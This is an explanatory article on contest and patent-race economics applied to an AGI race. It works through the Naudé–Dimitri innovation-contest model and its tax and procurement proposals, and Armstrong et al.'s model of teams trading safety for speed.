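# AI arms races as innovation contests, and whether competition yields a less safe AGI

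## What an innovation contest is and why a race to AGI may be one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Several companies are trying to build one, and economists have asked how their competition affects the result. One approach is to treat the competition as an innovation contest, in which rivals spend on research and the best or the first result wins a prize. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) take this approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* and warn that the race could produce "an inferior AGI from a human safety perspective".

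The EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that many writers use "AI arms race" for a competition between states for military superiority through AI. Naudé and colleagues use it for the competition to build the first AGI, whether or not anybody wants the AGI as a weapon. This competition is an innovation contest, which ends when somebody succeeds and collects the prize, whereas a weapons race has no natural end because each side keeps adding to its arsenal in response to the other. The two can overlap, since governments may want AGI for their armed forces, but the theory below is about the contest for a prize.

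### The standard contest

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contest by its contenders, the efforts open to them, the cost of those efforts, a prize, and a contest success function, which gives each contender's chance of winning based on everyone's effort. Lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and bids to host the Olympic Games all fit the definition. In an all-pay contest, the losers also bear the cost of their effort. Research works this way, since a company that spends billions on AGI has spent the money even if it comes second.

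The best-known success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, whose 1980 model *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls arguably the most popular in the literature. In its simplest form, a team's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose that n equal teams compete for a prize worth V. If one team spends x and the others together spend S, its expected gain is

V · x/(x + S) − x.

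The team does best to raise its spending until one more dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of extra winning chance, which happens when V · S/(x + S)² = 1. Because the teams are equal, they all end up spending the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Two teams therefore spend V/4 each, or V/2 in total, while five teams spend 0.16V each, or 0.8V in total. As more teams join, each one spends less, but total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Each team's expected profit, V/n², falls from a quarter of the prize with two teams to a twenty-fifth with five.

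This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 100 and each spends 25. Each wins half the time, so its expected gain is 25. If one team raises its spending to 35 while the other stays at 25, it wins 58% of the time, but its expected gain falls to about 23. If it cuts its spending to 15 instead, its expected gain falls to 22.5.

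Both teams would do much better if each spent only 5. The odds would still be even, and each would expect to clear 45. But a team whose rival spends 5 does best by spending about 17, which gives it a 78% chance of winning and an expected gain of about 60 after its spending. Both would benefit from restraint, but neither can count on the other to hold back. Corchón makes the same point more generally. Equal contenders would all be better off without the contest, because their spending only preserves the chances they would have had anyway.

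Tullock's formula also has an exponent, ε, which the simple case sets to one. The formula raises each team's spending to the power ε before working out the shares, so ε measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At ε = 0, every team has the same chance whatever it spends, so nobody has a reason to spend anything. At ε = ½, every team spends half of what the simple formula gives. How hard rivals race thus depends on both the size of the prize and how much a little extra effort improves the odds of winning it.

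### From lobbying to patents to AGI

Contest theory grew out of a worry about waste. Tullock in 1967 and Anne Krueger in 1974 studied rent-seeking, which is spending to capture a privilege such as a monopoly instead of producing something. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) reports that the early papers expected rivals to spend the whole value of the prize, and that later models of strategic behaviour found they spend less, as the two teams above do. It also shows that five to ten rivals are enough to spend nearly the whole value when they move one after another, but that it takes a very large number when they all move at once.

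A patent race is a contest to finish an invention first. In the model in Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms each make one investment in research, and the first to finish wins the prize V. A bigger investment makes an early finish more likely but not certain. The probability that a firm has won by a given date is its share of the industry's research rate multiplied by the probability that any firm has finished by then. This share is a Tullock-type contest success function. Loury found that extra rivals bring the invention forward even though each firm spends less. He also found that firms spend more than would maximise their joint profit, and that too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the socially optimal level, resulting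 in "excessively fast research".

In these models, "too fast" means that firms spend more to have the invention early than having it early is worth to society. The worry about AGI is different because it concerns harm from the invention itself, which these models leave out. Dasgupta and Stiglitz even concluded that firms may take too little risk, but they meant the risk of pursuing uncertain research, not danger to bystanders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the hazard with a model in which teams can skimp on precautions to finish first.

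Economists can apply results from one kind of contest to another because the games are closely related. Baye and Hoppe (2003) made this link explicit in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*. *Optimal Sequential Contests* adds that a patent race reduces to a Tullock contest when firms are patient. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model of today's AI companies directly on the patent-race papers.

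A race to AGI differs from some models of patent races in two ways. In the models of Loury and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, past research does not affect a firm's present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead, and *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a game is not really a race. AI developers, by contrast, carry their knowledge and data centres forward from one system to the next. The second difference is the prize. *Publish or Perish* describes a standard model in which the first inventor takes the patent and the market that comes with it, while the loser leaves. The first team to build AGI will not receive a patent on AGI itself, so what it wins, and for how long, depends on the technology and the market, and people who study both disagree about the answer.

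### How much the first team would win

The case for a winner-takes-all prize rests on feedback loops. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes several that could turn a head start into lasting dominance. Advanced AI might speed up research on still better AI, wide use of a system might generate data that improves it, and profits might pay for chips and data centres that a follower cannot afford. Sytsma modelled two rival economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the lead until the follower caught up, while in others a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. Lasting dominance was therefore a real possibility but not inevitable in this model, which assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under control throughout.

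*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that the prize is much smaller than talk of a race implies, mainly because knowledge leaks to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented campaigns in which three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its systems. Customers also don't seem locked in, since AI products show few of the network effects that keep people on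 a dominant platform.

Many investors seem to agree. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that many in the industry are betting on several winners, and quoted an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who thought a single dominant company would be the bigger concern.

This is good evidence about the market for present systems but weaker evidence about AGI, because the most important loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI, would reach full strength only when AI can do most of that research. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this loop would secure a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But they accept that a lead could last if self-improvement compounded exponentially, and they call the strategic advantages of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) potentially enormous. They also concede that some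 technological leads have held for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. AI depends on such factories for its chips, so part of a lead in AI might last for the same reason.

In Gan's model, a single parameter sets how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and it can take any value between the extremes of a lottery and a winner-takes-all race. At the value Gan uses, a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. Gan chose that value to make the model reproduce an assumed speed of research, so the 55% is an illustration rather than a measurement.

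The teams' behaviour also depends less on the size of the prize than on what they believe about it. A company that expects the winner to take everything has reason to race even if it is wrong. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race will bring one about in this way. Teams might then keep racing even if evidence showed that the prize is small and racing is a mistake.

### The safety claim

The argument from a contest to a dangerous AGI has four links, and evidence can break any one of them without touching the others.

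The reward for being first has to be far larger than the reward for being second. If a close runner-up earned nearly as much as the winner, a team would lose very little by spending a month on testing, and ordinary caution about reputation and lawsuits might be enough to make it do so.

The argument also assumes that safety work slows a team down. One reason to think it does is that, as Gan notes, safety research, research on new capabilities and service to customers all compete for the same chips. But a race would probably reward some safety work, since a system that reliably does what its users ask is safer in one respect and also easier to sell. The trade-off only has to hold for the work that prevents the worst outcomes, which may be the work customers notice least.

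The argument also requires that the winner's care decide the outcome for everyone. It does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the chance of disaster depends only on the precautions of the team that finishes first. Gan makes the harsher assumption that a catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all of them, so a careful winner does not protect anyone from a careless company in third place. This link would weaken if people could catch and correct a dangerous AGI after its release, the way a carmaker recalls a faulty model. The world could then recover from the accidents that haste caused.

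Finally, each team bears only part of the harm. Suppose there are three equal companies, and more speed at one of them slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. That company considers only its own loss, a third of the industry's. Gan calls the rest of the industry's loss the hazard externality. The company's calculation also leaves out everyone outside the industry. Fear for their own lives does not fully correct this, because developers who expect to die in the catastrophe can still ignore everyone else's death. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as the sharpest known case of a risk that everyone shares combined with a prize that goes almost entirely to one competitor.

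This link can cause harm even where the first does not hold. In Gan's model, companies develop faster than they would under a single limit that binds every developer, even when speed has no effect on who gets the prize. The contest makes them develop faster still.

The word "quality" causes confusion throughout this literature. In the economics of contests, it usually means performance, or how well the invention does what a judge or a buyer will pay for. The safety claim concerns how safe the invention is for humans, which buyers may be unable to see and may not pay for. Naudé and colleagues switch between the two within a few lines of their summary, warning of an AGI that is worse for human safety and then promising a better "quality of the AGI". A system can be high quality in the first sense and low in the second, as when a hurried team releases a brilliant system whose behaviour it has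 barely checked. A prize competition that produces better engines or software therefore shows that rivalry can raise performance. It is evidence about safety only if the judges rewarded safety, or if whatever makes the product work well also makes it safe.

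## The innovation-contest model of an AGI race

The 2024 chapter by Naudé and colleagues draws on a model that two of its three authors developed earlier. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018; revised journal version 2020), Naudé and Dimitri describe an all-pay contest to build an AGI capable enough to dominate every earlier AI system. Armstrong and colleagues had found that more teams can mean more danger, and Naudé and Dimitri asked how a government could influence the number of teams and their spending.

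### How the contest works

Two teams each decide how much research to do. If team i does an amount xᵢ and its rival does xⱼ, team i builds the dominant AGI with probability

pᵢ = aᵢ · xᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ).

This is Tullock's formula with two added numbers, a and b, that describe the difficulty of the task. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the best chance of success a team can have with its technology and know-how. A team with a = 0.8 would fail a fifth of the time even if it had no rival and did unlimited research. The number b measures how much research the team needs to get near that best chance. If b were zero, a team without a rival would reach it with almost no research. When b is positive, a lone team that does an amount b of research has half of its best chance of success.

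Somebody always wins Tullock's contest, but in this model the teams' chances of winning can add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that nobody builds an AGI.

The winner's prize is worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. Each unit of research costs team i an amount cᵢ, so cᵢ = 0.4 means that one unit costs 40% of the prize. The team's expected profit is pᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

In the standard contest, teams maximise this profit. Naudé and Dimitri assume instead that each team spends whatever gives it the highest chance of winning, provided it expects at least to break even. A developer might behave like this if its founders wanted AGI for its own sake and its investors asked only not to lose money. Naudé and Dimitri think money is only part of the motive, and mention a near-religious faith in technology as the saviour of humanity.

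The assumption makes the model easy to solve. More research always improves a team's own odds, so the team keeps adding to it until the need to break even stops it. That happens when the expected prize equals the cost:

aᵢ · xᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ) = cᵢxᵢ.

Dividing both sides by xᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ + xⱼ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ.

Naudé and Dimitri call the right-hand side team i's competition coefficient. It is the highest level of the two teams' combined research at which team i can still break even. Better technology raises it, while costlier or harder research lowers it. If the rival's research alone reaches this level, team i stays out. Otherwise, team i does enough research to bring the total up to its coefficient.

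### Why only the strongest team enters

Teams with different coefficients want different totals, so they cannot both get the total they want. Suppose b = 0.5 and c = 0.4 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the follower. The leader's coefficient is 0.8/0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the follower's is 1.0.

Suppose the follower starts by spending 1.0, measured in units of research. The leader can still break even if it adds 0.5, so it does. The total is now 1.5, at which the follower loses money, so it cuts back to 0.5. The leader then raises its spending to 1.0, so the follower would lose money by spending anything. The follower drops out, and the leader ends up spending 1.5.

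This is the only Nash equilibrium. The leader wins with probability 0.8 × 1.5/2 = 0.6, and its research costs 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so its expected profit is zero. With any number of teams, the one with the highest coefficient races alone. Several teams can enter only if they tie for the highest coefficient. In that case, the model determines their total spending but not each team's share.

Naudé and Dimitri concluded that a race to AGI is unlikely to have many contestants. They cited data showing that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, and estimated that there were at most about half a dozen serious contenders. They found this reassuring because they believed AGI would be harder to control if more teams competed.

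The model predicts that only one team will invest, not half a dozen, unless several have exactly equal coefficients. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are all investing at the same time, and their coefficients are unlikely to be exactly equal. A simpler explanation for the small field may be that a team needs an enormous amount of money to compete at all. The model has no such minimum, since a team can buy as little research as it likes.

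The prediction that only one team will compete also depends on the strong assumptions that teams know each other's strengths exactly, decide only once, and pay the same price for each unit of research however much they buy. A follower that overestimated its own technology would enter. Even one that judged it accurately might enter if the leader's costs rose as it ran short of chips and engineers.

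In this version of the model, the leader spends so much because of what it wants, not because of competition. Its coefficient depends only on its own technology and costs, so it would spend 1.5 and succeed with probability 0.6 even if the follower did not exist. Ten equally strong teams with a = 0.8 would also spend 1.5 between them, and the probability that one of them succeeds would still be 0.6.

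### What the teams want

Naudé and Dimitri then let the leader maximise profit while the follower still maximises its chance of winning. A profit-seeking leader stops when one more unit of research would add less to its expected prize than the unit costs, which happens when

a₁(b₁ + x₂)/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂)² = c₁.

Without a rival, this leader would spend 0.5. That is below the follower's coefficient of 1.0, so the follower now enters and raises total spending to 1.0. Putting that total into the leader's condition gives 0.8 × (0.5 + x₂)/1.5² = 0.4, so the follower spends 0.625 and the leader spends 0.375.

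The weaker team now spends more than the stronger one and is more likely to win, with a probability of 0.25 compared with 0.20. The probability that anyone builds an AGI falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The leader's expected profit nevertheless rises from zero to 0.05.

Naudé and Dimitri do not work through the case in which both teams want profit, but the leader's condition can be applied to each team. Both teams then enter, the leader is ahead again, and the chance of an AGI is slightly lower still. The table gives rounded figures for the three cases.

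| Goals | Leader spends | Follower spends | Leader wins | Follower wins | Somebody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to win | 1.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Leader wants profit, follower wants to win | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Both want profit | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Naudé and Dimitri contradict themselves about this result. Before presenting the model, they write that more teams will compete if the strongest one pursues success rather than profit. In their conclusion they write the opposite, which is what the mathematics supports. The strongest team drives out the others if it cares only about winning, but if it cares about profit it puts in less effort, which allows rivals to compete.

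The model suggests that a developer with a mission may push harder than one that answers to shareholders. It is hard to say which of the two is better for safety. A profit-seeking leader brings more teams into the race, which Naudé and Dimitri regard as dangerous, but it also makes a dominant AGI less likely. The model can't be used to weigh these effects against each other because it doesn't account for how dangerous the AGI is.

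### Where safety comes in

A team in this model chooses only how much research to do, so it cannot decide to test its system for longer or skip a precaution. Naudé and Dimitri call an AGI "friendly" if it serves human interests, but friendliness does not affect the odds, the cost or the prize in the basic contest. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write that Naudé and Dimitri model the race as a bidding contest but "do not discuss safety". This is true of Naudé and Dimitri's equations, though they discuss safety at length in the text.

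The model therefore cannot show that a contest produces a less safe AGI. Naudé and Dimitri take that link from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams can cut precautions to win. Naudé and Dimitri argue that the right policies would reduce the number of teams, which would lead to less skimping on precautions.

The two models are difficult to join in this way. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, chance determines each team's capability, and the team chooses only its level of precaution. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams choose their spending but have no precautions to relax. Neither model can be used to predict how a team would behave if it could choose both. The basic contest also ends with a single team, so a policy to reduce the number of teams would usually have no teams to remove. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model that avoids the problem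 by starting with two active firms and a risk of disaster that depends on how far the more advanced firm has progressed.

Naudé and Dimitri's equations give the probability that somebody builds a dominant AGI. If every such AGI were equally dangerous, anything that lowered this probability would make people safer, which is roughly how they reason about taxes. But on that assumption the danger comes from AGI itself, and would exist whether one team or ten were building it. The model also doesn't include when an AGI arrives, so a fall in the probability from 0.60 to 0.45 could mean that an AGI never arrives, or that it arrives ten years later, after ten more years of safety research.

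### The second prize

In this model, a second prize makes teams spend more, although we would expect it to make a race safer if a winner-takes-all prize makes the race dangerous.

The prize is the value of a useful AI system that falls short of a dominant AGI. Its name is slightly misleading, because any team that builds such a system can collect the prize, not just the runner-up, even if another team does so too. Naudé and Dimitri call this value α and set it between 0 and 1. A team's chance of ending up with only the lesser system is d · xᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ), where d plays the same role as a but is larger because the lesser system is easier to build. The sum of a and d cannot exceed one, because a team cannot end up with both results.

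The team's expected income now comes from both sources. It behaves as if its a had risen to a + αd, and its competition coefficient becomes

(a + αd)/c − b.

Without a second prize, a lone team with a = 0.4, and with b still 0.5 and c still 0.4, has a coefficient of 0.5. It spends 0.5 and builds a dominant AGI with probability 0.4 × 0.5/1 = 0.20. If d = 0.5 and a lesser system is worth 0.4, the coefficient rises to 0.6/0.4 − 0.5 = 1.0. The team then doubles its spending, and its chance of a dominant AGI rises to 0.4 × 1/1.5, or about 0.27. It also has a one-in-three chance of ending up with the lesser system.

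Naudé and Dimitri's printed formula for the chance of a dominant AGI would give 0.40 here, but it wrongly counts income from the second prize as extra probability of winning the first. The correct figure follows from their own definition of the contest and still supports their conclusion that a second prize makes a dominant AGI more likely.

A second prize can start a race that would not otherwise happen. With a = 0.2 and the same costs, the coefficient is zero and the team does no research. If the team can also earn 0.4 from a lesser system, with d = 0.5 as before, it spends 0.5 and has a 10% chance of building a dominant AGI. Developers that fund their AGI research by selling chatbots and coding tools are in a similar position.

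The account of this result changed between versions. The 2018 abstract claimed that an intermediate prize would "raise quality of research", increase the probability of a dominant AGI, and affect the quality of the eventual AGI. The 2020 abstract kept the claim about probability and dropped both claims about quality. This was the right correction, since the model represents neither quality nor safety. Both versions conclude that a second prize makes public control more urgent.

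It is strange, then, that both versions also recommend that governments offer second prizes. Naudé and Dimitri expect such prizes to raise the standard for competing, so that fewer teams can afford to take part and those that remain invest more in "a quality, friendly, AGI". In the equations, the extra spending raises a team's chance of building the AGI. It might also increase safety research if teams divided a larger budget in the same proportions as a smaller one, but a team in a hurry might not do that.

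A better argument for second prizes is that they could draw teams away from AGI towards something less dangerous. A company that could get rich from medical software might decide not to pursue AGI. The model excludes this possibility because the same research produces both results in fixed proportions. In the example, research that raises the chance of a lesser system by a given amount also raises the chance of a dominant AGI by four-fifths of that amount. Whether a second prize is a good idea probably depends on how far developers can separate the two kinds of work, and Naudé and Dimitri assume that developers cannot separate them at all.

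### A tax on unfriendly AGI

Naudé and Dimitri also propose that a government announce a tax on the team that builds the dominant AGI. The government would rate the AGI's friendliness on a scale f from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and take the share

t = 1 − f

of the prize. The maker of a perfectly friendly AGI would pay nothing, and the maker of a thoroughly unfriendly one would lose everything.

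Since the winner keeps only the fraction 1 − t, a team's competition coefficient falls to (1 − t)a/c − b. The team drops out once the tax reaches 1 − bc/a. For the leader in the first example, this threshold is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, which corresponds to a friendliness rating of 0.25. The next table shows how that leader responds as the rating falls.

| Friendliness f | Tax t | Leader spends | Chance of a dominant AGI |
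|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate tax of a quarter of the prize cuts spending by a third but lowers the chance of a dominant AGI only from 60% to 53%, because the last units of research were adding little to that chance.

The team in this calculation cannot reduce its tax by making its AGI friendlier, because f is fixed in the model. The tax works only by making AGI less worth building. In reality, a developer could respond by taking more care. Raising its AGI's score from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase its after-tax prize by a fifth, which might pay for a great deal of safety research. This seems the best reason for such a tax, but analyzing it requires a model in which developers choose how much to spend on safety.

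Under the equations, the tax can change which team enters. Suppose the leader's AGI would score 0.5 and the follower's 0.9. The tax lowers the leader's coefficient to 0.5, but the follower's only from 1.0 to 0.85, so the more careful follower now enters alone. Naudé and Dimitri do not discuss this case, but it is a stronger argument for their proposal than the general fall in spending, because here the tax improves the AGI that the winner builds.

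The abstract is less accurate about the effect of the tax. It says that taxation and public procurement together would lower the contestants' pay-off and "raise the amount of R&D needed to compete", but only the second prize raises that amount. The tax does lower the pay-off, but it also lowers the leader's spending, so a follower that escaped the tax would need less R&D to compete.

Naudé and Dimitri point out that a tax works like a negative second prize, so the two policies counteract each other. In the second-prize example, a 50% tax on the dominant AGI cancels the effect of a second prize worth 0.4. The team goes back to spending 0.5, and its chance of building a dominant AGI returns to 0.20.

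All of this assumes that the government can measure f. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey the harms that a tax on AI might target and how to measure each one. For catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, they call the capability, the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative". They also warn that a tax based on a poor proxy for harm will overtax some activities and undertax others. A developer would have an incentive to build an AGI that scores well on the government's test, even if the AGI is unsafe.

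The American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe tax things that are much easier to measure. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax, based on company stock, that would create a public fund with a stake in large AI companies. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Such taxes may be sensible for other reasons, but a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same amount if they had the same stock and used the same amount of electricity.

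The government would also collect the friendliness tax only after somebody had built the AGI, which may be too late if the AGI is dangerous enough to warrant a high rate. The threat of the tax could still work in advance if developers believed the government could collect from the owner of a world-dominating technology. Faivre and Cen also note that companies can move a taxed activity abroad, whereas the contest model assumes a single government that nobody can escape.

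### Public procurement

The last major proposal is that governments should buy AGI research. The 2018 model has no separate equation for procurement. Naudé and Dimitri present it as a practical way to pay for second prizes that also lets the buyer set conditions. They suggest conditions such as limiting the system's autonomy, barring it from having its own goals, favouring AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, or first building an AGI inside a virtual world. They take these ideas from the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubted that anybody could keep an AGI confined to a virtual world.

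Naudé and Dimitri also hope that a public buyer would coordinate the search and reduce wasteful rivalry. European Union law already provides for partnerships in which a public authority and selected firms develop a new product together. In the most ambitious version of the plan, a coalition of governments would lead the development of AGI, and unfriendly alternatives would be taxed heavily. Naudé and Dimitri accept that this amounts to nationalising AGI.

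A public project of this kind would change the contest far more than a second prize would, because it could end the rivalry within its territory. But Naudé and Dimitri observe that procurement may make research more open, and they cite Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A coalition that left out a major AI power might also turn a race between companies into a race between governments.

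Naudé and Dimitri (2021), in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, explain how public procurement works for ordinary AI. Under EU rules for pre-commercial procurement, a public authority describes a need that no existing product meets and invites several firms to propose solutions. It picks some of them to build prototypes, then asks a smaller group, ideally at least two firms, to produce a few working units for it to try. Hospitals have used the procedure to obtain robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light and a system for monitoring intensive-care patients remotely.

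These examples show that a public buyer can steer AI towards a useful purpose, but they are less encouraging about AGI. A hospital can try out a few disinfecting robots and send them back if they fail, whereas the first working AGI would already pose the danger that worried the buyer. Naudé and Dimitri discuss ways to check a supplier's claims, including outside audits and "red teaming", in which outsiders look for flaws. They also warn that a system that keeps learning may not remain as ethical as it was when the buyer approved it. That paper covers only the narrower AI of the time, not AGI.

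The 2021 paper includes the kind of variable that the race model lacks. A single firm chooses a level of ethics, e, and pays for each unit. A higher e makes the firm more likely to win a public contract, and a firm with e = 0 has no chance of one. If the firm wins the contract, the government pays it one sum for success and a smaller sum for failure. The firm therefore has a reason to spend on ethics even if its other customers do not care about it. *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024), a companion to the chapter on arms races, uses a simple model to make the same case for procurement.

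But this firm has no rival racing it to a discovery, and spending on ethics doesn't slow it down. In the 2021 equations, money spent on ethics raises the project's chance of success by as much as money spent on anything else. Taken literally, the equations imply that the firm would do best to spend its entire budget on ethics, since this would improve its odds of a contract without hurting development. Neither of these models includes the choice a developer in a real race might face between a month of testing and a month's lead.

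## Models in which teams skimp on precautions to win

Armstrong and colleagues released *Racing to the Precipice* in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. In their model, teams choose only how careful to be, and being careful slows them down. Several later models extend it.

### The price of being careful

Each of n teams starts with a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. (In Naudé and Dimitri's model, c stood for cost.) Each team then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AGI. That AGI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

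The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 4, the best possible team starts four points ahead of the worst, so skimping rarely decides the race. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake a fully careful rival by skimping.

A team values building a safe AGI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. Bova and colleagues point out that this makes a disaster equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AGI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high because the teams hate each other or because the winner gains a great deal at the losers' expense, so a winner-takes-all prize raises enmity even between teams that get on well.

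Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they all choose the same value of s, and no team wants to change it.

If one team lowers its s by a small amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The benefit of skimping is therefore es · ε/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case its AGI is now more dangerous by ε, so the cost is ε/n. The two are equal when es/µ = 1/n, which gives

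s = µ/(en).

If the right-hand side is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of a disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions (s = 1), each could expect 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 59.5% of the time and raise its expected payoff to about 0.54.

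With five teams, the probability of a disaster rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A team with many rivals will probably lose, and in this model a loser's carelessness harms nobody, so the team has less reason to take precautions.

### Knowing your own strength and your rivals'

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. A stronger team can now afford to be more careful, and each chooses

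s = c/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

If every team knows every capability, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth it as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.8 ahead causes a disaster 20% of the time, while one who is only 0.05 ahead does so 95% of the time.

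The table gives the probability of a disaster at µ = 1.

| Enmity | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The paper's abstract states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. This is right about their own capabilities, since teams are always safest when they know nothing. But in the table, adding knowledge of rivals either makes no difference or makes the race safer, though it makes the race more dangerous when enmity and µ are both higher. At e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams face no risk without information, a 33% risk with private information and a 42% risk with public information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge these mixed results in the body of the paper.

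This is because the danger comes from a different chance event in each case. With public information, a race is dangerous when the top two teams happen to be close together, and the probability of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ. With private information, a race is dangerous when all the teams happen to be weak, and the probability of that falls much faster, in proportion to 1/µⁿ.

### When more teams are safer

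Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams have no information or full information, but it can when they have private information. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that risk falls with more teams because only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is less likely to be weak. Their explanation leaves out that a team facing more rivals also has to be more capable before it stops skimping. With two teams, any team with a capability below 1.5 skimps, and with five teams, any team below 3 does. The winner falls below that threshold 14% of the time with two teams and 24% of the time with five. Risk still falls because the best of five teams is usually close to the threshold and skimps only a little.

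The exception is a weak argument for having more developers. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk has already fallen to about 5%. If the teams at µ = 4 learned each other's capabilities, moving from two teams to five would raise the risk from 12% to 27%.

### When the better team can lose

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same trade-off between safety and speed but added luck. They modelled two states, and the one with score k₁ beats the one with score k₂ with probability

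1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race and plays the same role as the exponent in Tullock's formula. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the original one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to skimp on precautions if doing so barely improves its odds of winning. They proved the result for the no-information and private-information cases. With public information, they proved only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck, though in their simulations risk rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m exceeds 20.

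They also revisited whether states should know about their rivals. Such knowledge can make a race safer if it reveals a wide gap, because the laggard sees that skimping on precautions will not help and the leader sees that it can be careful and still win. If it reveals a narrow gap, both sides skimp. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information was riskier than private information above about m = 6, and safer below it.

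When decisiveness falls, states that know they are level quickly become much more careful, because a small lead that would have won them the race now improves their chances much less. States that do not know where their rival stands adjust more slowly. A weak state in particular still fears that it is behind, and because luck now matters more, it has a better chance of winning with its unsafe technology.

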